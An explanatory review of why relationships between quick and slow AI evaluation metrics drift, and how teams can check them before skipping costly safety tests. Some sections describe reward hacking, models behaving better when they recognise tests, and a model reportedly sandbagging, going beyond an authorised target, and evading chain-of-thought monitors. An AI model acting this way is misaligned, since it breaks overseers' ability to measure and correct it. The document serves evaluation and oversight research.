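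Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, separate two sources of instability during pretraining: random movement of the weights and chance variation in a fixed model's answers. They reduce the first by averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints and testing the resulting model, and the second by sampling many answers to each problem.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained twelve small models in different ways, gave them all the same fine-tuning, and compared the rankings before and after. With one answer per problem, half of the 66 pairs of models switched places, so the early ranking predicted the later one no better than chance. When the researchers gave credit if any of 16 answers was correct, only 15 pairs switched. Fine-tuning had therefore reordered the models much less than the first comparison suggested. Part of the drop in switches may come from the more lenient criterion,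 which measures whether a model can solve a problem at all rather than how reliably it does so.

The lenient criterion also works badly for multiple-choice questions, because a model with several tries can guess the right option. On CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge exam, the rank correlation between score and training progress was 0.91 when the model gave a single answer, but 0.30 when it got credit if any of four answers was correct.

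### Ceilings and floors

A test stops distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly everything right. Suppose five models would score 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on the quick test if it had no upper limit, and score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on the slow one. The correlation would be 1. If the quick test has a maximum score of 100, the last three models tie on it, and the correlation drops to 0.88. If the next generation consists only of models like those three, the correlation can't be calculated, because the quick scores don't vary.

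Models near the ceiling still differ by a point or two, but these differences may have little to do with ability. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a manual check of models' errors on popular benchmarks, which found that wrong labels or bad questions accounted for more than half of the errors on most of the original benchmarks. A correlation based on such scores depends partly on which models' answers match the mistakes in the answer key.

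Floors have the same effect. In the reinforcement-learning study by Eshuijs and colleagues, several models showed no exploitation before training, so their early scores could predict almost nothing. The team can check for either problem by plotting the scores and looking for a cluster at one end. If adding questions of more suitable difficulty restores the old correlation, the test's limited range caused the change.

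### A less varied set of models

A less varied set of models lowers the correlation even if the line and the scatter around it stay the same. If the standard deviation of the quick scores becomes $k$ times what it was, the new correlation is

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 if the new models vary half as much as the original ones, and to 0.32 if they vary a quarter as much.

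The team should therefore compare the slope, the offset and the scatter for the two sets of models. If all three are the same, the narrower range explains the weaker correlation. This comparison works if the team chose the new models by their quick scores, or by something related to the slow scores only through the quick ones. If the team chose them by their slow scores, the slope would also change, even without any drift in the models.

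### New prompts and graders

Small changes to a test can change how models rank. Li and Ni compared 15 open models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With no solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2-1.5B. With two solved examples, Qwen2-1.5B was ahead by 16.6 points. Each lead was an average over 16 combinations of wording and answer order, and was too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

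The researchers found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons of two models on four benchmarks. Most involved Llama-3.2-3B, whose drop on the ARC questions depended on the prompt's layout and disappeared when they presented the solved examples as earlier turns in a chat. Averaging the two settings would have hidden 15 of the 16 reversals, because it produced a single winner in each.

The team can separate a change in the test from a change in the models by running last year's models under this year's protocol. If the correlation across those models also drops to 0.4, the new protocol is responsible. If it stays at 0.8, the change in models is. If only the grader has changed, the team can regrade saved answers without running the old models again, which helps when those models are no longer available.

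### Unequal preparation for a test

If measurement doesn't explain the change, the next possibility is that developers have prepared newer models better for one test than for the other. They might do this without cheating, by adding exam-style questions to the training data or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task, as distinct from training on the test questions themselves.

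They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to describe such practices. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same exam-style questions and mathematics problems. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer significant.

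The researchers also produced the gap on purpose. They fine-tuned only some of the older models on the same material, which gave those models an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups, the advantage fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. These results make it much more likely that preparation caused the original gap.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the format of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Newer models had no clear advantage over older ones when the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each possible answer, but they had a large one when the answers were listed as multiple-choice options, as in MMLU. If someone had used MMLU to predict scores on the original version of ARC, newer models would therefore have fallen below the line fitted to older models. The correlation among the newer models could still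 be high, because better preparation mainly shifts the line's offset.

The correlation can also weaken if developers within one generation prepare their models for the benchmarks to different degrees. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model separately on each benchmark's training questions. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

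The first principal component, which roughly measures general ability, explained 70% of the variance in scores before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. Many of the differences between benchmarks may therefore reflect what developers had trained their models for, rather than separate abilities.

Fine-tuning could also increase agreement just by raising weak models above floor-level scores or teaching them the answer format, in which case the increase would be partly a measurement effect. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the new rankings reflect real differences. Base models' rankings on predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning agreed closely with their benchmark rankings afterwards (tau = 0.78).

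The team could use the same method to find out why a relationship changed. If the old relationship returns once all models receive the same fine-tuning, unequal preparation explains the change. But this wouldn't make the quick test safe to use on the released model, which hasn't had that fine-tuning. All 24 benchmarks measured ability rather than safety. The method is harder to apply to safety tests, because training a model on examples of refusal changes the behaviour the team wants to measure.

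### Memorised label errors

Errors in the training data can reverse a relationship between metrics. Miller and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on data similar to its training set tends to rise linearly with its accuracy on data from a different source, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. This pattern lets developers expect a model that does better on familiar data to also do better on unfamiliar data.

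Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which the correlation becomes negative. In their main experiment, they trained more than 400 image classifiers to recognise objects in satellite photographs. The region where a photograph was taken gave a misleading clue to the right label. The results depended on whether the training labels contained errors and whether the models memorised them:

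- With clean labels, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data had a positive correlation.
- With many wrong labels, the correlation was negative among models that fitted every training label.
- With the same wrong labels, the correlation stayed positive, though weaker, among models that didn't fit them all, for example because training stopped early.

A model can memorise a wrong label only by relying on details that have nothing to do with the right answer. Each detail has little effect on familiar data, but the effects add up if new data shift many of them in an unhelpful direction at once. For a simplified linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the probability of misclassifying a shifted example that the model originally got right is at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$. With the other quantities held constant, $\Gamma$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of irrelevant details the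 model uses.

As the dataset grew in the linear simulations, accuracy on familiar data kept rising while accuracy on unfamiliar data fell. With a constant rate of label errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

These experiments used image classifiers and simple linear models, so they don't show that the same thing happens in language models. The risk is probably greatest in fine-tuning, where a model may see a small set of examples many times and people often disagree about the right label. If the correlation between the team's tests is negative only among models that have fitted their fine-tuning data completely, memorised errors are a plausible cause. Retraining a small model with corrected labels would give stronger evidence.

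### Learning phases

Some changes are a normal part of training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tracks how language models' predictions change during training. It compares the probability a model gives to a word with simple statistics from the model's training text. The simplest is the word's overall frequency, and others use how often the word follows the previous one to four words.

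Early in training, the models' probabilities correlated most strongly with word frequency. That correlation then fell as the correlation with the two-word statistic rose, and so on up to five words. The order was the same in all the models tested, which covered three architectures, two training datasets and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Different random seeds gave almost identical curves. By step 80, the predictions of models with different architectures trained on the same text correlated at 0.93 or more.

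These results show that a correlation can rise and fall predictably without any fault in training. The correlations are over words within one model, so they don't show that two safety metrics go through phases. A team that compared one run before a correlation's peak with another run after it could mistake the change for a difference between training recipes.

The team can compare runs at the same stage of learning, for example at the same training loss. If the relationship then matches, the runs differed earlier because one was further along in learning. A change that appears at the same stage across several seeds is unlikely to be an accident of one run. When the evidence comes from a single run, the team has to remove trends the metrics share before looking for phases.

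### Optimising for the quick test

Goodhart's law states that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. Researchers can use a small model to show why, and to separate the effects of choosing models by their quick scores from the effects of training them to raise those scores.

Let $q$ be a model's slow score, which for simplicity measures safety perfectly. Let the quick score be

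$$x=q+g$$

where $g$ is everything else that affects the quick test, such as familiarity with its format. If $q$ and $g$ are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1, the two tests correlate at 0.71, and the best prediction of $q$ rises by 0.5 for each point on the quick test.

Suppose the team picks the best of 100 models by quick score. That model will be about 3.5 points above average on the quick score but only about 1.8 points above average on the slow score. The difference is $g$. If the team keeps the top tenth of a large set of models, the correlation between the two scores among those models is only 0.38. The line hasn't changed, so this is another case of a narrower range.

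Training on the quick test can change the line. Here are three ways this could happen, each starting from the original correlation of 0.71:

| Effect of training on $g$ | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Raises $g$ by 3 points in every model | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Raises $g$ by different amounts, so that its standard deviation is 2 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| The same, but models with higher $g$ tend to have lower $q$ (correlation −0.8) | −0.45 | −0.33 |

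In the first row, the correlation doesn't reveal the change, but the old line now predicts slow scores that are 1.5 points too high. In the last row, models improve their quick scores in ways that make them less safe, so choosing the model with the highest quick score means choosing a less safe one.

The team can check whether models have learned something specific to the quick test by keeping a second version that nobody uses for training or selection. If scores have improved much more on the original than on the second version, the models probably have. The second version won't help detect habits that raise scores on both, such as a confident tone that the grader scores highly, so the team also needs to run slow tests at several points during training.

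### Experiments with reward models

Researchers have studied this effect most closely with reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and then train a language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The predicted reward is a proxy for what people prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023. Because human judgement is expensive, they replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model and trained proxy reward models on its choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their finding that the gold reward first rose with the square root of the language model's distance from its starting version, then levelled off or fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes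 a typical pattern in which the proxy score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and eventually declines. Within such a run, the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards would be positive before the gold reward peaks and negative afterwards.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $K$ be the distance the model has moved, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For any positive number $t$, the average gain in gold reward can't exceed

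$$\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The value of $t$ that makes this limit smallest is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives a maximum gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set another limit. With $M$ comparisons, and a probability $p$ that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt, the full result is

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Moving further from the starting model helps only up to a point set by the data. Beyond that, optimisation can keep raising the proxy reward, but the comparisons contain too little information to guarantee that the gold reward will also rise.

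In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold model, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The researchers then picked the answer with the highest proxy reward from up to 8,192 candidates. The highest gold reward reached this way grew with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as the theory predicted. This growth is very slow, since raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

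The exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, a difference that wasn't significant. With the larger proxies and noise-free choices, the evidence favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training the language model itself.

The results suggest plotting both scores against how far training has moved the model, instead of relying on one correlation for the whole run. If the quick score keeps rising after the slow score levels off, over-optimisation is a likely cause. Stopping earlier or collecting more data might help, although the experiments suggest that the benefit of extra data grows only slowly.

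### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. They also found evidence that the awareness makes models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule.

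If a model gets better at recognising tests, its safety score can improve without any change in how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. Its measured rate of harm is 9.8% if it recognises 2% of the test cases, 8.1% if it recognises 20.6%, and 1% if it recognises all of them, while its rate in real use stays at 10%.

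This would change the relationship between the team's tests if models could recognise one more easily than the other. If the quick test used obviously artificial scenarios and the slow test used realistic ones, newer models would look safer on the quick test than older models with the same score on the slow test. The result would resemble optimisation for the quick test, even if nobody had trained models on it.

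The team can compare cases where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with cases where it doesn't. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, since the most extreme scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise. A better check is to present the same scenarios with and without the details that reveal the test. If harmful behaviour is more common without them, recognition was probably lowering the score. If the scores don't differ, neither check rules out an effect of recognition, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and the rewritten scenarios may still contain clues.

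## Relying on a metric relationship in a safety decision

A relationship between two metrics can be stable enough for one decision but not for another. A team choosing between two training recipes only needs small models to rank the recipes correctly, but a team skipping a safety test needs one score to predict another closely. Developers might rely on a metric relationship to replace a costly test, claim that safety has improved more than capability, predict a large model's scores from those of small ones, or raise an alarm during training.

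### Replacing a costly safety test

Much of the work on cheaper evaluation uses fewer questions from the same benchmark. *PACE* (2026) reviews several such methods and notes that little work addresses the harder problem of predicting an agent's score on an expensive benchmark from a mix of other, cheaper ones. A subset is the safer substitute because it shares the original's subject and scoring. The harder problem has a long history in medicine, where, according to *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), clinical statisticians have repeatedly found that a cheap measurement can't stand in for the outcome that matters.

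To skip the slow test, the team needs both the fitted line and the scatter around it to stay the same. If both scores are normally distributed and standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best prediction of the slow score is $rx$, where $x$ is the quick score and $r$ is the correlation between the two. The prediction error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which rises from 0.44 to 0.80 if $r$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Predicting the average for every model would give an error of 1, so at $r = 0.6$ the quick test removes only a fifth of the error.

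Now suppose the team considers a model unsafe if its slow score is below −1, which is true of about 16% of models. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a model with quick score $x$ is unsafe is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1-rx}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

The table shows what happens if the team clears a model without the slow test only when this chance is at most 1%:

| $r$ | Prediction error | Chance that a model with an average quick score is unsafe | Quick score needed | Share of models cleared |
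|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.1% | 0.02 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 4.8% | 0.49 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 10.6% | 1.44 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 14.7% | 4.06 | 0.002% |

If the team notices that the correlation has fallen to 0.6, it can raise the cut-off and will only have to run more slow tests. If it doesn't notice, it will keep clearing models with quick scores of 0.02, even though these now have a 10% chance of being unsafe. The share of cleared models that are unsafe rises from about 0.1% to about 4%. A shift in the offset can do more damage, even if the correlation stays at 0.9. If every slow score drops by one standard deviation, a model at the old cut-off has a 49% chance of being unsafe.

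Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the rule works. A rule that cleared every model would be right 84% of the time, because only 16% are unsafe. Accuracy also treats both kinds of error equally, although holding back a safe model means running a slow test, while clearing an unsafe one may harm people. The team should therefore set a separate, stricter limit on how often the rule clears unsafe models.

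Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out a rule of this kind for updates to products built on language models. A company ships an update if the probability that it fails to help users is below one limit, abandons it if the probability that it helps is below a second limit, and runs a live experiment otherwise. The team's slow test takes the place of the live experiment. With a 1% limit on wrongly clearing a model and a 10% limit on wrongly rejecting one, the team would run the slow test on 46% of models when $r$ is 0.9 and on 92% when $r$ is 0.6.

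When a proxy is very weak, a decision rule should send every case to the slow test. Schultzberg's rule did this when he tried it on 183 experiments with news headlines. The proxy was a language model's rating of how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. To ship a headline on its rating alone, the rule would have required an improvement of 134 points, which is impossible on the 100-point scale used.

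The reliability of these limits depends on how accurately the relationship is estimated. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5% limit on wrongly shipping an update, a fifth of the rules fitted to 100 past updates exceeded the limit, compared with 6% of those fitted to 400. A team with ten past models should expect to exceed the limit more often, and would need a higher cut-off to compensate.

Schultzberg also distinguishes comparing systems from comparing changes to a system. Even if models with high quick scores also have high slow scores, a new training method that raises the quick score may not raise the slow one. A team deciding whether to adopt such a method needs a record of how both scores moved after similar past changes.

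### Claiming more progress in safety than in capability

Ren and colleagues recommend that developers claim a safety improvement only if it is larger than capability alone would explain. To check this, a developer can fit a line that predicts safety scores from capability, using models trained without its new safety method, and then measure how far its new model lies above the line. If the line predicts 70 and the model scores 78, the method appears to have added 8 points. This comparison works only if the line's slope and intercept also hold for new models. If better pretraining data has raised new models' safety scores by 8 points at the same capability, the method may have contributed nothing.

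The relationship between a benchmark and general capability seems to change over time. ANLI, a language test, and ImageNet-A, an image test, use examples chosen because they fooled earlier models. Ren and colleagues suggest that both may once have measured something separate from general capability. By 2024, their correlations with capability were 0.82 and 0.98, respectively. A researcher who still treated them as independent of capability would have credited safety work with gains that came from ordinary capability progress.

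Training the same model with and without the new method makes the old line unnecessary. Ren and colleagues consider this kind of norm weak because later researchers often ignore it once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer metrics that exclude capability by design, such as root-mean-square calibration error instead of the Brier score.

Models with similar capability can differ considerably in safety. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in models' ranks for avoiding blackmail or leaking, and 57% for resisting jailbreaks. A line fitted across the whole industry could therefore be the wrong baseline for any one company, although the study included only a few models from each.

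### Predicting a large model from small ones

A developer choosing between recipes only needs small and large models to rank them in the same order. To predict that the large model will pass a safety threshold, the developer also has to know how the score itself changes with size. Mahadik and colleagues' results give reason for caution in both cases, since a training statistic that ranked settings perfectly at 1.7 billion parameters was almost useless at 4 billion.

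Predictions become less certain with distance even if the relationship is a perfectly straight line. Suppose a developer fits a line to the scores of $n$ small models, with $x$ now standing for the logarithm of model size and $s$ for the scatter around the line. The standard error for a new model is

$$s\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

With ten small models, this is $1.05s$ for a new model of average size and $1.45s$ for one whose size is three standard deviations above the average. The formula assumes the line continues, so it doesn't account for the main danger, a bend that begins above the largest model tested.

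A developer can look for such a bend by holding out the largest model it can train, predicting that model's score from the scores of smaller ones, and then testing it. A large error is a good reason not to trust the next prediction. An accurate prediction supports an extrapolation of about the same length, but not one ten times longer.

### Raising an alarm during training

If a team uses a quick metric as an alarm, *changes* in the metric must track changes in behaviour within a single run. The metric must move when behaviour gets worse, and early enough for the team to act. A high correlation between score levels is little help, as the OmniVChat run showed.

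The team needs two rates to stay stable: the share of harmful changes that trigger the alarm and the share of harmless checkpoints that do. Even with a false alarm rate of 1% per checkpoint, 39% of healthy runs with 50 independent checkpoints would trigger at least one alarm. The team can wait for a second alarm before stopping the run, but it then reacts later to real problems.

Acting on an alarm can also make it less informative. Suppose 10 of 100 runs go wrong, the alarm catches 8 of them, and the team discards those. Only 2 of the remaining 92 runs are bad, which is an improvement, but the alarm detects neither of them. Running the same alarm again on the remaining models therefore gives the team no new evidence that they are safe.

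*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a similar effect that can arise when developers monitor models' written reasoning. Developers may read the reasoning to find out how a model cheats on its training tasks, then fix the tasks. Over many runs, this could favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal the cheating, even if developers never reward or punish the reasoning directly.

### What correlations show about safety

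Ren and colleagues think measured correlations should guide safety research. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and closely follows capability, they argue, that property will probably improve as models become more capable, so researchers should work on problems that scale won't solve. They distrust attempts to identify those problems by argument alone. Similar arguments suggested that ANLI and jailbreak tests both measured robustness separately from capability, but only the jailbreak tests did.

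They don't conclude that more capable models are safer overall, because capability also makes models more useful for building weapons. They also count some changes in a correlation as success. For example, if every developer adopts a defence that works better in stronger models, robustness will start to rise with capability, and researchers can move on to other problems.

The opposing view is that these correlations describe only models that developers have already built. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues formally that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in some reference set does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy score also has the highest target score. A correlation also does not identify a cause. Capable models may do well on safety tests because the companies that build them also spend more on safety training. If so, a company that only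 scaled up its models would see no safety benefit.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rejects the claims that every proxy becomes harmful and that more optimisation always makes the target worse. It recommends validating a proxy under the pressures it will face in use. This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' advice to reassess benchmarks as training changes.

The two sides disagree more about research priorities than about release decisions. A correlation across past models is reasonable evidence about which problems may shrink with scale, and a mistake there mostly wastes research time, unless everyone abandons the same problem. Approving a model for release based on the same correlation is much riskier, because the mistake may affect users before anyone measures it.

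People also disagree about whether alignment-relevant traits, such as honesty and willingness to accept correction, occur together. Those who think so point to emergent misalignment. If bad traits spread together in training, good ones might too, and a test of one could substitute for tests of the rest.

Training can tie a desired trait to an unwanted one. Rewarding helpfulness, for example, might make a model more honest or more flattering. Also, the models that score highest on one trait may not score highest on another trait correlated with it. If two normally distributed traits correlate at 0.9, about 86% of the models in the top half on one are in the top half on the other, but only 54% of those in the top 1% on one are in the top 1% on the other. This overlap at the top would be larger in distributions where a shared cause dominates at the extremes.

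Comparisons across models give little support for the idea that these traits form a single bundle. Desai and colleagues often found near-zero or negative correlations between tests of refusal, bias and unsafe content. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared twelve models on how well they follow instructions about their own reasoning and how easily a monitor can learn from that reasoning. The correlation depended on the instruction and the monitoring test. But these results come from different finished models, while emergent misalignment concerns what training does to one model. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to train a model increasingly hard on one trait and measure whether the others still change with it.

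Researchers also disagree about whether models could be getting worse while fixed metrics look good. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and argue that benchmark scores, training rewards and safety metrics can all improve while the properties they stand for remain uncertain. The design of existing tests makes this plausible. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had already defined, so a new kind of failure could leave the scores on those benchmarks unchanged.

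But uncertainty about a property is not evidence that it has got worse, and a rising score may reflect a real improvement. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a suspicious pattern isn't enough to diagnose a failing proxy without evidence of the underlying mechanism. The fixed metrics alone can't settle the disagreement, because it is about the gap between those metrics and an independent measure of the same property.

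### When a monitor sees less

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use monitors, often other language models, to read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes it from faithfulness, because reasoning can contain useful clues even if it doesn't accurately explain how the model reached its answer.

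In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes avoided detection during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. Its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

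Over the same generation, OpenAI's measures of alignment improved. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. A drop in flags is hard to interpret when monitorability is falling too. Let $m$ be the share of tasks in which a model misbehaves and $s$ the monitor's sensitivity, the share of that misbehaviour it catches. Without false alarms, the flag rate is

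$$f=ms$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, so it flags 1.8% of tasks. If the flag rate for the next model is 0.9%, that model may misbehave half as often, or it may misbehave just as often while the monitor catches only 45% of cases. In the second situation, the chance that an unflagged task involved misbehaviour rises from 0.2% to 1.1%, even though the lower flag rate looks like an improvement.

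These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's halved flag count may well reflect better behaviour. But the drop is weaker evidence of that to the extent that the flags depended on the model's reasoning. Tests that count actions avoid this problem. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes one in which a model given a difficult or impossible task might go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none.

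A developer can estimate $s$ by running the monitor on known cases of misbehaviour, then divide the flag rate by $s$ to estimate the misbehaviour rate. The easiest way to collect such cases is to tell a model to misbehave, but a model told to hide its actions may be harder to catch than one that misbehaves unprompted. The developer should therefore report a range. If $s$ could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.90, a flag rate of 0.9% means a misbehaviour rate between 1% and 2%. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

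### A working procedure

The team with the quick and slow tests should first write down which models its estimate covers, including their developers, sizes, release dates and training stages. It should also decide which models to pool before it computes anything, because careless pooling can lead to too many mistakes. Schultzberg fitted a rule to two groups of product changes combined, although the proxy was unrelated to the outcome within each group. In the group with the weaker results, 10.6% of the changes shipped under the rule were mistakes, against a limit of 5%.

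Next, the team should choose how much drift it will tolerate and build that into the cut-off. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.9 and a 1% limit gave a cut-off of 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.49, the limit would still hold if the correlation fell to 0.8 or if every slow score dropped by 0.43 standard deviations, but not if both happened. The higher cut-off reduces the share of models the team clears without the slow test from 49% to 31%. The team can then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a larger change than the margin allows.

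Some events should cancel the old estimate until the team has checked it on the new models:

- A new training stage, or much more reinforcement learning than before.
- A new reward, especially one that depends on the quick test or on the model's reasoning.
- A model larger than any in the original set.
- A new architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning.
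- A new version of either test, including its prompts and grader.

Even an unchanged grader can bias a comparison, because it may respond differently to a new model's style. Schultzberg gives an example in which the new version of a system gives good answers 2 percentage points more often, but the grader is 3 points less likely to mark a good answer from it as good. The measured effect is −0.25 points, and adding more questions makes this estimate more precise without removing the bias.

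The team should also keep running the slow test on some models that the quick test would clear. Otherwise the team will have slow scores only for models with poor or borderline quick scores, and its data won't show whether the relationship still holds among the cleared models. Schultzberg recommends choosing these audits at random, so that they represent the decisions the rule makes.

A few audits can detect a shift in the offset but cannot rule out rare failures. If ten audited models all pass, the team can rule out only failure rates above 26% with 95% confidence. Comparing the slow scores with their predicted values is more informative than counting passes. With a correlation of 0.9, five audits give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about half a standard deviation in the slow scores, using a one-sided test at the 5% level and treating the old line as known. If the stakes are high and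 there are only a few releases a year, the team should run the slow test on every release.

The team should publish the coefficient with its interval, the fitted line, the scatter around it and the full list of models, including those it left out. Wang and colleagues also ask developers to state the decision a score is meant to support and the kinds of error it makes. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, access date, settings, prompts and grader. They also suggest adding a safety margin, as engineers do, by treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use. A team that clears models with a quick test in place of a slow one needs one margin for the gap between the two tests and another for the gap between the slow test and real use.
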